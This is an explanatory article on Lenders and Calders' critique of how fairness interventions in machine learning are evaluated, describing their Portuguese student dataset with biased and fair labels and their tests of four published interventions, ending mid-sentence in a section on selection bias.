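# Lenders and Calders on whether fairness interventions work in real life

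## How are fairness interventions usually tested, and what is wrong with the test?

Banks, employers and public agencies use software that learns from past decisions how to make new ones. If those past decisions were discriminatory, the software tends to repeat the discrimination. A fairness intervention is a change to the software's training data, learning algorithm or output that is meant to reduce discrimination. Computer scientists have proposed many such interventions since about 2009, usually with an experiment meant to show that the intervention works.

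Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders, of the University of Antwerp, argue that the usual experiment measures the wrong thing. Calders helped start the field when he and Faisal Kamiran posed the problem in 2009, and he later supervised Lenders' doctorate. Lenders and Calders presented their alternative in a short conference demonstration, *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (2022), and a full paper at the ACM Symposium on Applied Computing, *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023). Chapter 4 of Lenders' thesis, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (2024), follows that paper and is free to read.

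### Learning from past decisions

A bank that wants to automate its lending starts with a table of past applicants. Each row holds what the bank knew about one person, such as age, occupation and credit history, and a label that records whether that person got the loan. A learning algorithm searches the table for patterns that distinguish approved applicants from refused ones. It uses these patterns to produce a classifier, a model that assigns a label to new applicants.

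This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for refusal from bad ones, so if loan officers turned women down for being women, the model can learn that pattern too. Deleting the column for sex may not help, because other columns correlate with it. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained a decision tree on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The rate of favourable predictions was 16.48 percentage points higher for men than for women when the tree used the sex column, and 16.65 points higher when it did not.

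That gap is the discrimination score: the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. A score of zero means demographic parity, the condition that both groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate. For a model *f*, where *f(x)* = 1 is the favourable decision for person *x*, it reads:

P(*f(x)* = 1, given that *x* is a man) = P(*f(x)* = 1, given that *x* is a woman)

Demographic parity is a contested definition of fairness because it ignores real differences in eligibility between the groups. It is also the simplest definition, and much of the early work aimed to achieve it.

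An intervention can come before, during or after training. Kamiran and Calders' "massaging", used before training, flips some refusals in the disadvantaged group to approvals and an equal number of approvals in the advantaged group to refusals, starting with the borderline cases, until the training data satisfy parity. In their example of ten job applicants, where employers accepted four of five men and two of five women, one swap is enough. Methods used during training change the learning algorithm, for instance by having it maximise accuracy subject to a fairness constraint. Methods used after training adjust only the model's output, often by setting a different cut-off score for each group.

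### Accuracy as the price of fairness

To test an intervention, researchers usually set aside some of the past decisions, train the model on the rest with the intervention in place, and have it decide the cases they set aside. They then measure how close it came to the fairness goal and how often it agreed with the recorded decisions. They consider the intervention successful if the model reaches the goal and loses little accuracy.

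The census experiment is a typical case. One of Kamiran and Calders' methods duplicates some borderline training records and drops others until men and women have equal rates of high income. It lowered the decision tree's discrimination score from 16.48 to 3.32 percentage points and its accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. By the usual standard, this is an excellent result. In *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010) had recommended a different method, which changes how the tree is grown, on the same grounds. It left less discrimination than earlier methods, "with only little loss in accuracy".

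This yardstick rests on the fairness-accuracy trade-off, the supposed rule that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. Kamiran and Calders proved a version of it for a classifier that reproduces every recorded label. Lowering that classifier's discrimination score reduces its accuracy by at least the reduction in the score multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population. In the census data, women are about a third of the records and the labels have a discrimination score of 19.45 points, so full parity would lower a perfect classifier's accuracy by about 6.4 points. The proof is sound, but "accuracy" in it means agreement with the recorded labels, which are the reason the intervention was needed.

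### Four loan applicants

Lenders illustrates the problem with a made-up bank and two models that learned from its sexist past decisions.

| Applicant | Amount | Credit history | Bank's decision | Model A | Model B | Deserved decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, woman | 10k | No defaults | No loan | No loan | Loan | Loan |
| 2, woman | 40k | Had defaults | No loan | Loan | Loan | Loan |
| 3, man | 30k | Unknown | No loan | No loan | Loan | Loan |
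| 4, man | 12k | No defaults | Loan | Loan | Loan | Loan |

The bank approved one of the two men and neither of the women. Model A approves one man and one woman, and Model B approves everybody, so both satisfy demographic parity. Model A matches the bank's decisions in three cases out of four (75%) and Model B in one (25%), so the usual test favours Model A. No model that satisfies parity could beat it here because, by Kamiran and Calders' formula, removing a 50-point gap between two groups of equal size lowers accuracy by 25 points.

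Now suppose all four applicants would have repaid. Model A then scores 50% and Model B 100% against the decisions the applicants deserved, so their order reverses even though neither model has changed.

A third model, which is not in the thesis, could refuse everyone. It would satisfy parity, since both groups would have an approval rate of zero, and its decisions would match the bank's in three cases out of four. It would tie with Model A on the usual test, although none of the four applicants would get the decision they deserve.

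Lenders chose the last column of the table, and a different choice would give a different winner. If the bank had wronged only applicant 2, Model A would score 100% and Model B 50%. The example therefore shows that we cannot tell which model is better from the bank's decisions alone, but it gives no reason to prefer the more generous model.

### The argument and its reach

People use a fairness intervention because they believe that a biased process gave some applicants the wrong decision. A good intervention should differ from the recorded decisions in exactly those cases. When accuracy is measured against the recorded decisions, each of these differences counts as an error, just like a real mistake. Accuracy therefore cannot show whether the intervention succeeded. Lenders calls it "internally inconsistent" to seek high accuracy on labels that one does not believe.

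A little algebra gives the size of the problem. Call the recorded decision the biased label and the outcome a person deserved the fair label. Let *q* be the share of people whose biased label is wrong, and *b* the share of those wrong labels that a model reproduces. Every wrong label that the model reproduces counts as a success on the biased labels and a failure on the fair ones, and every one that it corrects counts the other way round. Hence:

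accuracy on fair labels = accuracy on biased labels + *q*(1 − 2*b*)

In the loan example, *q* is three quarters. Model A repeats two of the three wrong labels and loses 25 points, while Model B repeats none and gains 75. Nobody can work out *q* or *b* from the biased data.

Two models can therefore also swap ranks whenever their accuracy on the biased labels differs by less than 2*q*. The decision tree in the census experiment lost 1.75 points of accuracy to the intervention. If one label in a hundred were wrong, the intervention could have raised accuracy on the correct labels. This is the extreme case, in which the ordinary tree repeats every wrong label and the adjusted tree corrects them all, but published comparisons between interventions often rest on differences of this size or less.

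So a ranking of interventions by their fairness-accuracy trade-off may be wrong, but that doesn't mean the interventions fail. Some may be better than their published scores, because part of the accuracy they appeared to lose came from repeating prejudice. Biased labels can still help rule out bad models, such as one that decides by coin toss, which also satisfies demographic parity. Lenders accepts that recorded decisions, for all their faults, carry information about who is eligible. In some problems the labels are correct to begin with. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a bank that uses ethnicity as a stand-in for something it cannot observe, such as whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage. In that case, accuracy on the recorded outcomes is a reasonable goal, even though the bank may predict repayment quite well and still discriminate illegally.

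Changing the definition of fairness does not avoid the problem. Equal opportunity, a common alternative to demographic parity, requires that among people who merit the favourable decision, each group receives it at the same rate. In practice, researchers also use the recorded labels to determine who merits it. In the bank's records no woman has a favourable label, so the rate for women cannot be calculated. Demographic parity depends only on the model's decisions, so label bias distorts the measured accuracy but not the measured fairness.

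### From a hidden truth to simulated bias

Calders recognised this problem long before the Antwerp dataset. When Kamiran and Calders listed the assumptions behind their 2011 experiments, they conceded that "insisting on high accuracy may be debatable" where a biased process produced the labels. They had a reasonable argument for insisting on it anyway. Any other measure would require an assumption about which people had the wrong label, and would favour algorithms that rested on the same assumption.

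Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, made an assumption of that kind explicit. In their model, every person has a true label that nobody observes, and a labeller who wants to be accurate but is prejudiced overwrites it. They assume that, among all labellings with a given amount of bias, the biased labelling is the one closest to the true labelling, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. From this they derived an equation that links the two labellings and rearranged it to recover the true one. A developer can apply the method by giving some training examples more weight than others, retraining, checking the remaining bias and adjusting the weights again, without changing any labels.

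The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. One assumption is that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness condition. Working out the equation for demographic parity shows another, that prejudice multiplies the odds of a favourable label by the same factor for every member of a group. A labeller who marks down only the boys who go out a lot, for example, would violate this second assumption.

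Jiang and Nachum's hidden label also suggests a better test, which is to train on the biased labels and score on the true ones. This requires data with both kinds of label, which Wick, Panda and Tristan got by simulation in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They generated some datasets from scratch. For others, they took the COMPAS records of criminal defendants in a Florida county, treated the recorded reoffending as the truth, and added controlled amounts of bias to the labels. They then compared an ordinary classifier with three fairness-aware ones, including one that used Kamiran and Calders' reweighing, which weights training examples to balance the groups.

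The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary classifier when scored on the biased labels, which is consistent with a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. But they were more accurate when scored on the unbiased labels, and their lead grew as the researchers added more label bias.

The strength of this evidence depends on the simulation's assumptions. In their main experiments, Wick and colleagues assumed that "we're all equal", meaning that the true label is statistically independent of group membership. If the true labels satisfy parity, it is unsurprising that pushing a model towards parity brings it closer to them. Wick and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that the result was still not guaranteed, since a random classifier is perfectly fair but useless. They also ran the COMPAS test without the assumption, and found that the fairness methods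 lowered accuracy even on the unbiased labels when label bias was low, and helped only once it was large enough.

When the data had selection bias, a distortion in who appears in it, both the reweighing method and a method that penalised unfairness during training overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. *How to be fair?* (2024) revisited these results to separate the two kinds of bias. NeurIPS accepted *Unlocking Fairness* in 2019, though the reviewers liked the ideas much more than the experiments.

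### What simulated bias leaves out

Lenders agrees that simulation gives a researcher full control, and she had used it herself in earlier work on detecting discrimination, but she thinks the simulated bias is too simple. In several studies, researchers arbitrarily changed the labels of people in the disadvantaged group, regardless of their other characteristics. Real prejudice depends on how a person's sex or race combines with those characteristics, so a method that corrects a uniform penalty may do nothing about a penalty that falls on only some members of a group.

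She also objects to the assumption that groups are equal. Sex and age may well correlate with jobs, education and other things that are relevant to a decision, even when the decision is fair.

A simulation could avoid both of these problems. The general formula in Wick and colleagues' paper leaves room for a more selective prejudice, and their second COMPAS test did not rely on equal groups. The harder problem is that the person who decides what the simulated prejudice looks like is often the developer of the algorithm being tested. Developers design their method around a theory of how discrimination arises. If they generate the test data from the same theory, the method will do well, but the test won't show how it handles discrimination that works differently. Lenders describes this with a borrowed phrase, "making up the data to suit the algorithm". Kamiran and Calders kept using the biased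 labels in 2011 because of much the same worry.

More elaborate simulations would not remove this problem, because someone has to design them too. Lenders and Calders wanted a prejudice that no algorithm designer had specified, so they collected it from people's guesses about how real students had done in an exam.

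## How was a dataset with both biased and fair labels made?

The students attended two public secondary schools in the Alentejo region of Portugal in the 2005–06 school year. In *Using Data Mining to Predict Secondary School Student Performance* (2008), Cortez and Silva tried to predict which of them would fail mathematics or Portuguese. The students' records later became public, and Lenders and Calders added a second, biased label to them.

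### The students and their grades

Cortez and Silva had 788 students fill in a questionnaire in class about their families, study habits, free time and drinking. They matched the answers to the schools' paper reports, which gave each student's absences and three grades per subject, one for each period of the school year. They discarded 111 questionnaires that they could not match, which left 677 students. The resulting 1,044 records include 395 for mathematics and 649 for Portuguese, so at least 367 students appear in both sets.

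Lenders says she and Calders pooled the two subjects and dropped every record with a final grade of zero. This left 430 records of boys and 560 of girls, from which they drew 428 of each at random. They needed equal numbers because they planned to show each participant four boys and four girls.

A student's fair label is favourable if their final grade was at least 10 out of 20, the lowest passing grade. By this measure, 84.3% of the girls and 80.8% of the boys passed.

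### Why call the real grade fair?

Lenders gives three reasons for treating the exam results as fair labels. Every student had the chance to take the exam, whereas a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Teachers usually grade with a fixed rubric, which makes the results fairly objective. And the girls' pass rate is only 3.5 percentage points higher than the boys'.

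The strongest point is that everyone took the exam, so no outcomes are missing. The similar pass rates are weaker support, because they suggest fair grading only if boys and girls deserve to pass at about the same rate. That is close to the assumption of equal groups that Lenders criticised in simulations.

The argument from rubrics depends on what the grade measures. Lenders calls the grade the result of the third exam of the course, but in Cortez and Silva's data it is the final grade from the school report. According to Angelo and Reis (2020), in *Gender Gaps in different Grading Systems*, teachers in Portugal usually grade homework, oral presentations, participation and behaviour as well as tests.

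Angelo and Reis (2025), in *Gender Gaps in Different Assessment Systems*, compared teachers' grades from 2007 to 2018 with scores on national exams, which teachers at other schools mark without knowing the student's name. In most subjects, teachers' grades were more favourable to girls than exam scores were. The difference was small in the two subjects in the Antwerp dataset. Among final-year students with the same mid-range exam score, girls' grades from teachers were higher than boys' on average, by 0.11 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.15 in Portuguese. Boys did relatively better on the exams whether their teacher was a man or a woman.

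Prejudice is only one possible explanation. Girls may hand in more homework, or do worse under the pressure of a single exam. The comparison also leaves out secondary students whose teachers had failed them, so we can't learn much from it about who narrowly fails. If the real grades do slightly favour girls, the Antwerp dataset somewhat understates how much the biased labels disadvantage boys.

### The pilot study

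Lenders and Calders expected people to underestimate boys because of common stereotypes that boys are lazier and less mature at school. They tested this in a pilot study using eight real records, four of boys and four of girls, with the same four grades (8, 10, 13 and 15) in each group.

Participants saw a short profile of each student that listed eight attributes, which were the reason for choosing the school, the parents' education, weekly study time, absences, nights out, weekend drinking, free time and whether the student was in a relationship. Each profile also had a first name that indicated the student's sex. About half of the participants saw names that matched the students' true sex, and the others saw the same profiles with the sex swapped. Everyone ranked the eight students by expected performance and guessed a grade for each. If the same profile got lower grades under a boy's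 name, the name was the likely cause.

The pilot also tested whether priming, or showing people suggestive material before they decide, could trigger prejudice. About a third of the participants saw three example students, two boys with grades of 5 and 10 and a girl with 17. Another third saw a graph of risk factors that supposedly hurt boys more. In the graph, for example, having more than six absences made boys about 15% more likely to fail and girls only about 4%. The rest saw neither.

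On three of the eight profiles, participants guessed lower grades when the student had a boy's name, with p-values of 0.023, 0.046 and 0.046. On a fourth, which described a student who studied for less than two hours a week and drank heavily at weekends, the effect of the name depended on the priming (p = 0.001). Participants who had seen the graph guessed about 3 points higher for the girl than for the boy, while those who had no priming guessed 0.6 points higher for the boy. Those who had seen the three example students guessed 1.6 points higher for the boy, so the examples seem to have backfired. On the two profiles of students who studied for more than five hours, neither the name nor the priming had a detectable effect.

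The three results for the name alone are weak individually. None would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, here eight. They are more convincing together. If names made no difference and the tests were independent, fewer than one pilot in a hundred would produce three or more results significant at 0.05, and these three all went against boys. However, the tests are not fully independent, because the same people judged all eight profiles.

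The number of participants is also unclear. Lenders reports 157 after removing poor responses, but her breakdowns by condition and by gender both add up to 169, which also fits the statistical tests. The analysis evidently included all 169.

### The main study

Between January and March 2022, 107 volunteers did the same task, each with a different set of eight students, until every record had a guess. Lenders recruited them through social media and two websites where people fill in each other's surveys. About 69% were women and 94% were under 35. Leaving out one participant, 40 first saw the graph, 34 saw the example students and 32 saw neither, so about 70% had just seen material suggesting that boys do worse.

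Each student's biased label depends on a single participant, so nobody can tell whether a particular wrong guess came from prejudice or an ordinary mistake. Ordinary mistakes were very likely because the task was hard. Without earlier grades, the best of Cortez and Silva's models was right for 85.0% of students in Portuguese and 70.6% in mathematics, only slightly better than the 84.6% and 67.1% that a rule passing everyone would have scored. Those models used about thirty attributes. The most useful was the number of past class failures, which was not among the eight in the profiles.

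Lenders acknowledges this noise and says it was intentional, since real decision-makers are inconsistent too. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the "biased" labels contain a good deal of error as well as prejudice.

### Turning guesses into labels

Two rules turn the participants' answers into a pass or fail. The pass-fail rule gives a student a biased pass if the participant guessed a grade of at least 10. The ranking rule uses only the order in which a participant ranked the eight students. The top two pass, the bottom two fail, and the middle four keep their real result. Failing two students per participant accounts for only 214 of the 284 biased fails, so the other 70 must be students in the middle four who really failed.

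Lenders chose the ranking rule for the experiments because the pass-fail rule was too lenient. Of the 149 students who had actually failed, 100 would have been labelled as passing under it. Most interventions aim to help people who were wrongly refused, so she wanted labels with more wrongful refusals.

Lenders had criticised researchers who make up data to suit their algorithms, and choosing a labelling rule to match what the algorithms can correct is a mild version of the same thing. Another drawback is that half of the biased labels are copies of the fair ones.

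The ranking rule gives these results:

| | Real pass, biased pass | Real pass, biased fail | Real fail, biased pass | Real fail, biased fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 307 | 54 | 17 | 50 | 428 |
| Boys | 241 | 105 | 7 | 75 | 428 |

The pass rate is lower on the biased labels than on the fair ones, falling from 84.3% to 75.7% for girls and from 80.8% to 57.9% for boys. The discrimination score therefore rises from 3.5 points to 17.8. Among students who really passed, 15% of the girls and 30% of the boys are labeled as failing in the biased data. Among those who really failed, 25% of the girls and 9% of the boys are labeled as passing.

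Of the 856 biased labels, 183 (21.4%) are wrong. This share is *q* in the formula that links accuracy on the biased labels to accuracy on the fair ones. With *q* this large, a model could in principle score 40 points lower than another on the biased labels and still score higher on the fair ones.

Much of this error comes from the rule itself. The rule fails 214 students, but only 149 really failed, so even perfect rankings would have failed at least 65 students who had really passed. Random rankings would have failed a quarter of the students of each sex who had really passed. Compared with random rankings, the participants' rankings hurt boys and helped girls. They were also somewhat informative, since about 26% of the students ranked in the bottom two had really failed, compared with 16% of those in the middle and 11% of those in the top two.

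The bias against boys also appears under the pass-fail rule, where 87.6% of girls and 72.7% of boys pass according to the biased labels, a gap of 15 points. Lenders states that 79.46% of the boys who really passed keep their pass under this rule, but her counts, 267 out of 346, give 77.2%. The discrepancy does not affect the later experiments, which use the ranking labels.

### Which students lost out

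Lenders then ran an algorithm that searches for traits shared by students with the same kind of wrong label. Students who studied for less than two hours a week stood out most. Of these 272 students, 94 had passed but received a biased fail. The same happened to 66 of the 191 students who drank most at weekends. Undeserved passes went mainly to girls, especially girls who drank little, but there were only 24 of them, too few for a reliable pattern.

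Boys make up most of both groups with many undeserved fails, and within these groups a student's sex made little difference. Among students who studied little, 36% of the boys and 32% of the girls got an undeserved fail. Among the heaviest drinkers, 34% of the boys and 37% of the girls did. Lenders concludes that boys did worse overall partly because more of them had the habits that participants associated with failure.

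That explanation accounts for only part of the gap. In her counts, among students who studied for two hours or more, 16% of the boys and 8% of the girls received an undeserved fail. If the boys had studied as long as the girls, the gap would have shrunk by a little over a third. Other habits may account for some of the rest, so these figures can't isolate the effect of sex. The pilot, which swapped names, is better evidence of that effect.

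Lenders had found this unevenness missing from simulated data. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for building assumptions about bias into a model's training, describes the basic form of label bias with four probabilities, the chance of an undeserved fail and of an undeserved pass in each group. In this dataset, the chance of an undeserved fail is 15% for girls and 30% for boys, and the chance of an undeserved pass is 25% for girls and 9% for boys. A simulation based on these four numbers would produce a table much like the one above. But it would treat a boy who studies for ten hours a week the same as one who studies for one hour, whereas the participants treated them differently.

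### Can the labels support a test of fairness?

Exam results can be accurate and still reflect unequal opportunities, since some of these students may have had private lessons or more help at home. Lenders accepts this and says the dataset should be used to test whether an intervention removes label bias, not whether it makes up for unequal chances before the exam. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), who reused the data in *ABCFair*, also think some bias probably remains in the real results, but consider them far less biased than the guesses. This weaker claim is easier to defend and is enough for a rough comparison of interventions.

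The priming is a more serious difficulty, because the experiment was meant to collect a prejudice that no researcher had designed. Lenders replies that real decision-makers also come to their work with different assumptions, and that the pilot had found an existing bias against boys. But two thirds of the pilot's participants had also seen priming material, and the three results for names alone are averages over everyone. The effect of the name did not differ significantly between the conditions, so there is no sign that priming caused those results. Still, the researchers pushed the prejudice in a chosen direction, though the participants decided which boys it would harm. A cautious user could keep only the guesses of the 32 participants who saw no priming, but that would leave just 256 students.

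The participants were also not teachers, and nothing depended on their answers, so their guesses are poor evidence of how Portuguese teachers treat boys. This matters less for testing algorithms, because the labels only need to contain a realistic kind of prejudice, and a stranger judging someone from a short profile is fairly similar to a loan officer reading a file. The experiment cannot show whether young volunteers are prejudiced in the same way as loan officers.

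The 856 records come from at most 677 people, so at least 179 students appear twice, once for each subject. Lenders mentions that this can happen but doesn't recommend a way to divide the data into training and test sets. If a researcher divides it at random, some students will end up in both sets with almost the same profile, which may make a model look more accurate than it is.

The original questionnaire recorded sex only as male or female, so the dataset contains nothing about discrimination against students who are neither. Lenders regrets this and warns against generalising from only 856 records. Defrance and colleagues note that datasets with both kinds of label are rare and often small. With 856 records, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so a difference of a point or two between interventions could easily be due to chance.

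## Which interventions held up on the fair labels?

Lenders and Calders tested four published interventions on the student data. Their 2022 demonstration covered massaging and situation testing, which correct the training labels. Their 2023 paper added the meta-fair classifier and exponentiated gradient reduction, which change how a model learns from the labels without altering them.

### Correcting the training labels

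Massaging, the label-swapping method that Calders and Kamiran introduced in 2009, needs a way to find the borderline cases. It trains a model on the biased labels to score each student's chance of a pass. Boys with a fail go on a promotion list, highest score first, and girls with a pass go on a demotion list, lowest score first. The number of labels to flip at the top of each list, *M*, is:

*M* = discrimination score × number of girls × number of boys ÷ number of students

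The number of labels to change for each sex is 0.178 × 428 × 428 ÷ 856, or about 38. Changing 38 boys' labels from fail to pass and 38 girls' labels from pass to fail leaves 286 students of each sex passing. An ordinary classifier then learns from the altered labels.

Kamiran and Calders start with borderline cases because changing those should have "a minimal effect on the accuracy". They keep the number of favourable labels fixed because they have in mind a bank or university with a limited number of loans or places to give.

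Situation testing is named after a method of gathering evidence of discrimination, in which investigators send an employer pairs of applicants who differ only in, say, their sex. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini turned it into an algorithm in 2011. For each boy labelled as failing, the algorithm finds the most similar boys and the most similar girls in the data and compares how often each group passed. If the girls' pass rate is higher by more than a chosen margin, it treats his fail as discrimination and changes it to a pass. It never changes a girl's label, and a boy who studied little keeps his fail if similar girls failed too.

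### Constraining what the model learns

The meta-fair classifier comes from Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*. It minimises error subject to a limit on how far apart the groups may be. For demographic parity, the limit is:

lower group's pass rate ÷ higher group's pass rate ≥ τ

A τ of 1 requires equal pass rates, while a τ of 0.8 lets the lower rate be four fifths of the higher one. A constraint on a ratio is hard to optimise directly, so the algorithm solves a series of easier problems and keeps the most accurate solution. In each problem, every group's pass rate must lie between two fixed bounds, such as 60% and 75%. The name includes "meta" because a user can replace the pass rate with many other measures, such as the share of favourable decisions that are mistaken.

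*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) proposed exponentiated gradient reduction, which works with any learning algorithm that accepts different penalties for different mistakes. The method trains a classifier, checks how far each group's pass rate is from the overall rate, and adjusts the penalties. If too few boys pass, it raises the penalty for failing a boy and lowers the penalty for failing a girl, then trains again. It stops when neither new penalties nor a new classifier would improve the result by more than a small tolerance.

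The final model is a mixture of all the classifiers trained. For each student, it picks one of them at random and uses that classifier's decision, so two students with identical profiles can get different results. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, up to the tolerance, no other mixture that meets the constraint makes fewer errors on the training data. In the Antwerp experiment, the training labels are the participants' biased guesses, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors measured against the exam results.

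### The experiment

Lenders used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the records into ten parts, trains a model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. She combined massaging, situation testing and the reduction method with three ordinary classifiers: logistic regression, a random forest (a collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined) and a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network). The meta-fair classifier builds its own model, so it has only one version.

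Lenders also trained each ordinary classifier without any intervention, once on the fair labels as an upper baseline and once on the biased labels as a lower one, bringing the total to sixteen models. All except the upper baselines learned from the biased labels that the ranking rule produced, and she scored them against both versions of the labels.

The discrimination score does not depend on the labels, so each model has the same score in both tests and only its accuracy can differ.

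### The results, method by method

Lenders and Calders show the scores in a chart, with accuracy marked from 70% to 80% and discrimination from 0.2 to zero, but don't give exact figures. The upper baseline had the highest accuracy and the least discrimination on the fair labels.

Massaging and the reduction method lowered the discrimination score compared with no intervention, but according to Lenders they also lowered accuracy on the fair labels. Both looked effective on the biased labels. This difference between the fair and biased labels is the experiment's central result. Lenders calls what the methods did "window dressing". They made the pass rates of boys and girls more equal without ensuring that the students who passed deserved to.

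Situation testing looked more promising. When followed by logistic regression, it gave results that Lenders considers satisfactory, though they depended a good deal on the classifier. The same was true of the reduction method. Picking the best of three versions after seeing the scores makes a method look somewhat better than it is, particularly with so few students.

The meta-fair classifier had acceptable accuracy but a relatively high discrimination score, and Lenders concludes that it is not appropriate for this task. The default settings could explain the score more simply. She used the defaults of AIF360, an open-source software library, which sets τ to 0.8 for this classifier. This means the boys' pass rate must be at least 80% of the girls', and in the biased labels it is already 77%. If 75.7% of girls pass, as in those labels, only 60.6% of boys need to pass, which leaves a gap of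 15 points. A model could therefore keep most of the bias and still satisfy the constraint.

The reduction method had a much stricter target. Its default tolerance in AIF360 is 0.01, which keeps each group's pass rate within about one percentage point of the overall rate on the training data. The two methods' different targets, 0.8 and 0.01, probably explain part of the difference in their results in this experiment. A fair comparison would give both the same target.

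### A contradiction in the text

Lenders writes that the lower baseline, which uses no intervention, performed worst on the fair labels in both accuracy and fairness. A few sentences later she writes that massaging and the reduction method were less accurate than no intervention. These statements cannot both be true of the same classifier.

The later statement is more likely to be what she meant. It agrees with her conclusion that these interventions "degrade the accuracy on the fair labels", and the earlier one may only compare the two baselines with each other. But if the lower baseline was the least accurate, massaging improved both accuracy and fairness, and the charge of window dressing has little support. The abstract of *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* is more cautious, stating only that some interventions that do well on the usual test do not necessarily do well on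 the unbiased labels.

### How equal pass rates can make labels worse

Lenders leaves it to later research to explain why some interventions fail. Her label counts suggest one reason why massaging fails. The arithmetic below is not in the thesis, and it concerns the training labels, not a trained model's predictions.

Before massaging, 673 of the 856 biased labels agree with the fair ones. Suppose the method picked 38 boys to change from fail to pass and 38 girls to change from pass to fail, all at random. Of the 180 boys with a biased fail, 105 had really passed, so about 22 of the 38 changes to boys' labels would be correct and 16 wrong. Of the 324 girls with a biased pass, only 17 had really failed, so about 2 of the 38 changes to girls' labels would be correct and 36 wrong. Agreement with the fair labels would fall from 673 to about 645.

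All the damage comes from the demotions, which take passes away from girls. The participants were too harsh on boys, but they were not too generous to girls, since they also failed 54 girls who had actually passed. Demoting girls therefore balances old errors by adding new ones. The table compares random massaging with other ways of equalising the pass rates.

| Change to the biased labels | Agreement with biased labels | Agreement with fair labels | Deserving girls who pass | Deserving boys who pass |
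|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 78.6% | 85.0% | 69.7% |
| Pass 38 boys and fail 38 girls | 91.1% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| Pass 76 boys | 91.1% | 80.1% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Fail 76 girls | 91.1% | 70.7% | 65.1% | 69.7% |
| Pass everyone | 66.8% | 82.6% | 100% | 100% |

Passing 76 boys, failing 76 girls, and passing 38 boys while failing 38 girls each change 76 labels and produce a discrimination score of zero. They are almost ten points apart on the fair labels, though they would do equally well on the usual test.

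The table also makes the charge of window dressing less clear-cut. Random massaging lowers accuracy, but it nearly closes the gap in pass rates between deserving boys and deserving girls, which was 15 points in the biased labels. About 22 deserving boys gain a pass and 36 deserving girls lose one. Whether this is progress depends on which matters more, equal treatment of the two groups or the total number of people wronged. Lenders reports only accuracy and the discrimination score, which cannot separate these effects. Because she had fair labels, she could have reported the pass rates of deserving boys and girls.

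Real massaging picks borderline cases, so it may do better than random choice. With perfect choices, it would promote 38 boys who had really passed and demote all 17 girls who had really failed, plus 21 other girls. Agreement would then rise to 707. But the model that ranks the candidates learns from the biased labels and may reproduce the participants' stereotypes. Of the 105 boys with an undeserved fail, 66 studied for less than two hours a week. If the model reproduces the participants' low opinion of short study hours, it would put these boys near the bottom of the promotion list, and massaging would tend to miss them.

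Situation testing has an advantage here because it only turns fails into passes. Even changing boys' fails in the biased labels to passes at random would be correct 58% of the time, so it would improve the labels on average. This may explain why the method did relatively well, though nobody has checked which labels it changed.

### A model that passes everyone

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the benchmark. A rule that passes every student uses no information about any of them, yet it agrees with 82.6% of the fair labels and has a discrimination score of zero. It is more accurate than the biased labels, and probably than most of the models in Lenders' chart. Even a model trained on the fair labels can do little better, since Cortez and Silva's best models barely beat the same rule without earlier grades.

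The biased labels mark a third of the students as failing, but only 17% really failed, so a method that passes more students will usually be more accurate on the fair labels, whether or not it removes the prejudice against boys. Some of situation testing's success may come from this. A good score on both of Lenders' measures therefore doesn't prove that an intervention found the students whom the participants had wronged.

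One remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of really passing students whom a model passes and the share of really failing students whom it fails. A model that passes everyone scores only 50%, because it gets every failing student wrong. The biased labels score 80.7%, and random massaging lowers that to about 75.1%. So the case against random massaging does not depend on the reward for leniency, but the ranking of Lenders' sixteen models might.

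Which errors matter most also depends on the decision. A school can pass every student who deserves it, so it can correct the boys' labels without failing any girls. But a bank with a fixed lending budget cannot approve more men without refusing someone else, so the fixed total that Kamiran and Calders built into massaging makes more sense there. Lenders likewise warns against reading too much into her results, because an intervention's effectiveness depends on the field and the data. She recommends using the dataset alongside other test cases to get a rough idea of an algorithm's performance and weaknesses.

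## Have later tests confirmed the finding?

Later studies support Lenders and Calders' finding that biased labels can make a poor fairness intervention look good. Results differ on whether interventions reduce real accuracy, which seems to depend on the kind of bias in the data.

### Fair worlds and distorted data

In *How to be fair?*, Marco Favier, Calders and two colleagues at Antwerp imagine a fair world where a fairness condition, such as demographic parity, holds. Some process distorts this world, and developers see only the distorted data. An intervention works if it can use that data to produce a model that would be accurate in the fair world.

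Label bias does not affect a model's discrimination score, so zero is still the right target. But reaching zero isn't enough, because an intervention that changes decisions about the wrong people can move the model further from the fair world.

Selection bias removes some people from the data but leaves the labels correct, and zero can then be the wrong target. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. In each group, 50 people have a degree. 80% of those with a degree are qualified, compared with 20% of those without one, so half of each group is qualified. Suppose half of the qualified women never enter the data. This leaves 30 women with a degree, including 20 who are qualified, and 45 without one, including 5 who are qualified.

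A model that predicts the true chances gives every applicant with a degree 80% and everyone else 20%. In the fair world, its average prediction is 50% for both sexes. In the data, the average is still 50% for men but (30 × 80% + 45 × 20%) ÷ 75 = 44% for women, so the correct model appears to discriminate against women by 6 points. If an intervention closed this gap by adding 6 points to every woman's predicted chance, women in the fair world would average 56% and men 50%.

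Favier and colleagues prove that this happens generally. The members of a group left in the data have a lower average true chance of being qualified than the whole group if selection keeps qualified members less often than unqualified ones, and a higher one if it keeps them more often. The only exception is when the recorded features carry no information about who is qualified.

The proof starts from the formula that turns the chance *p* observed in the data into the true chance:

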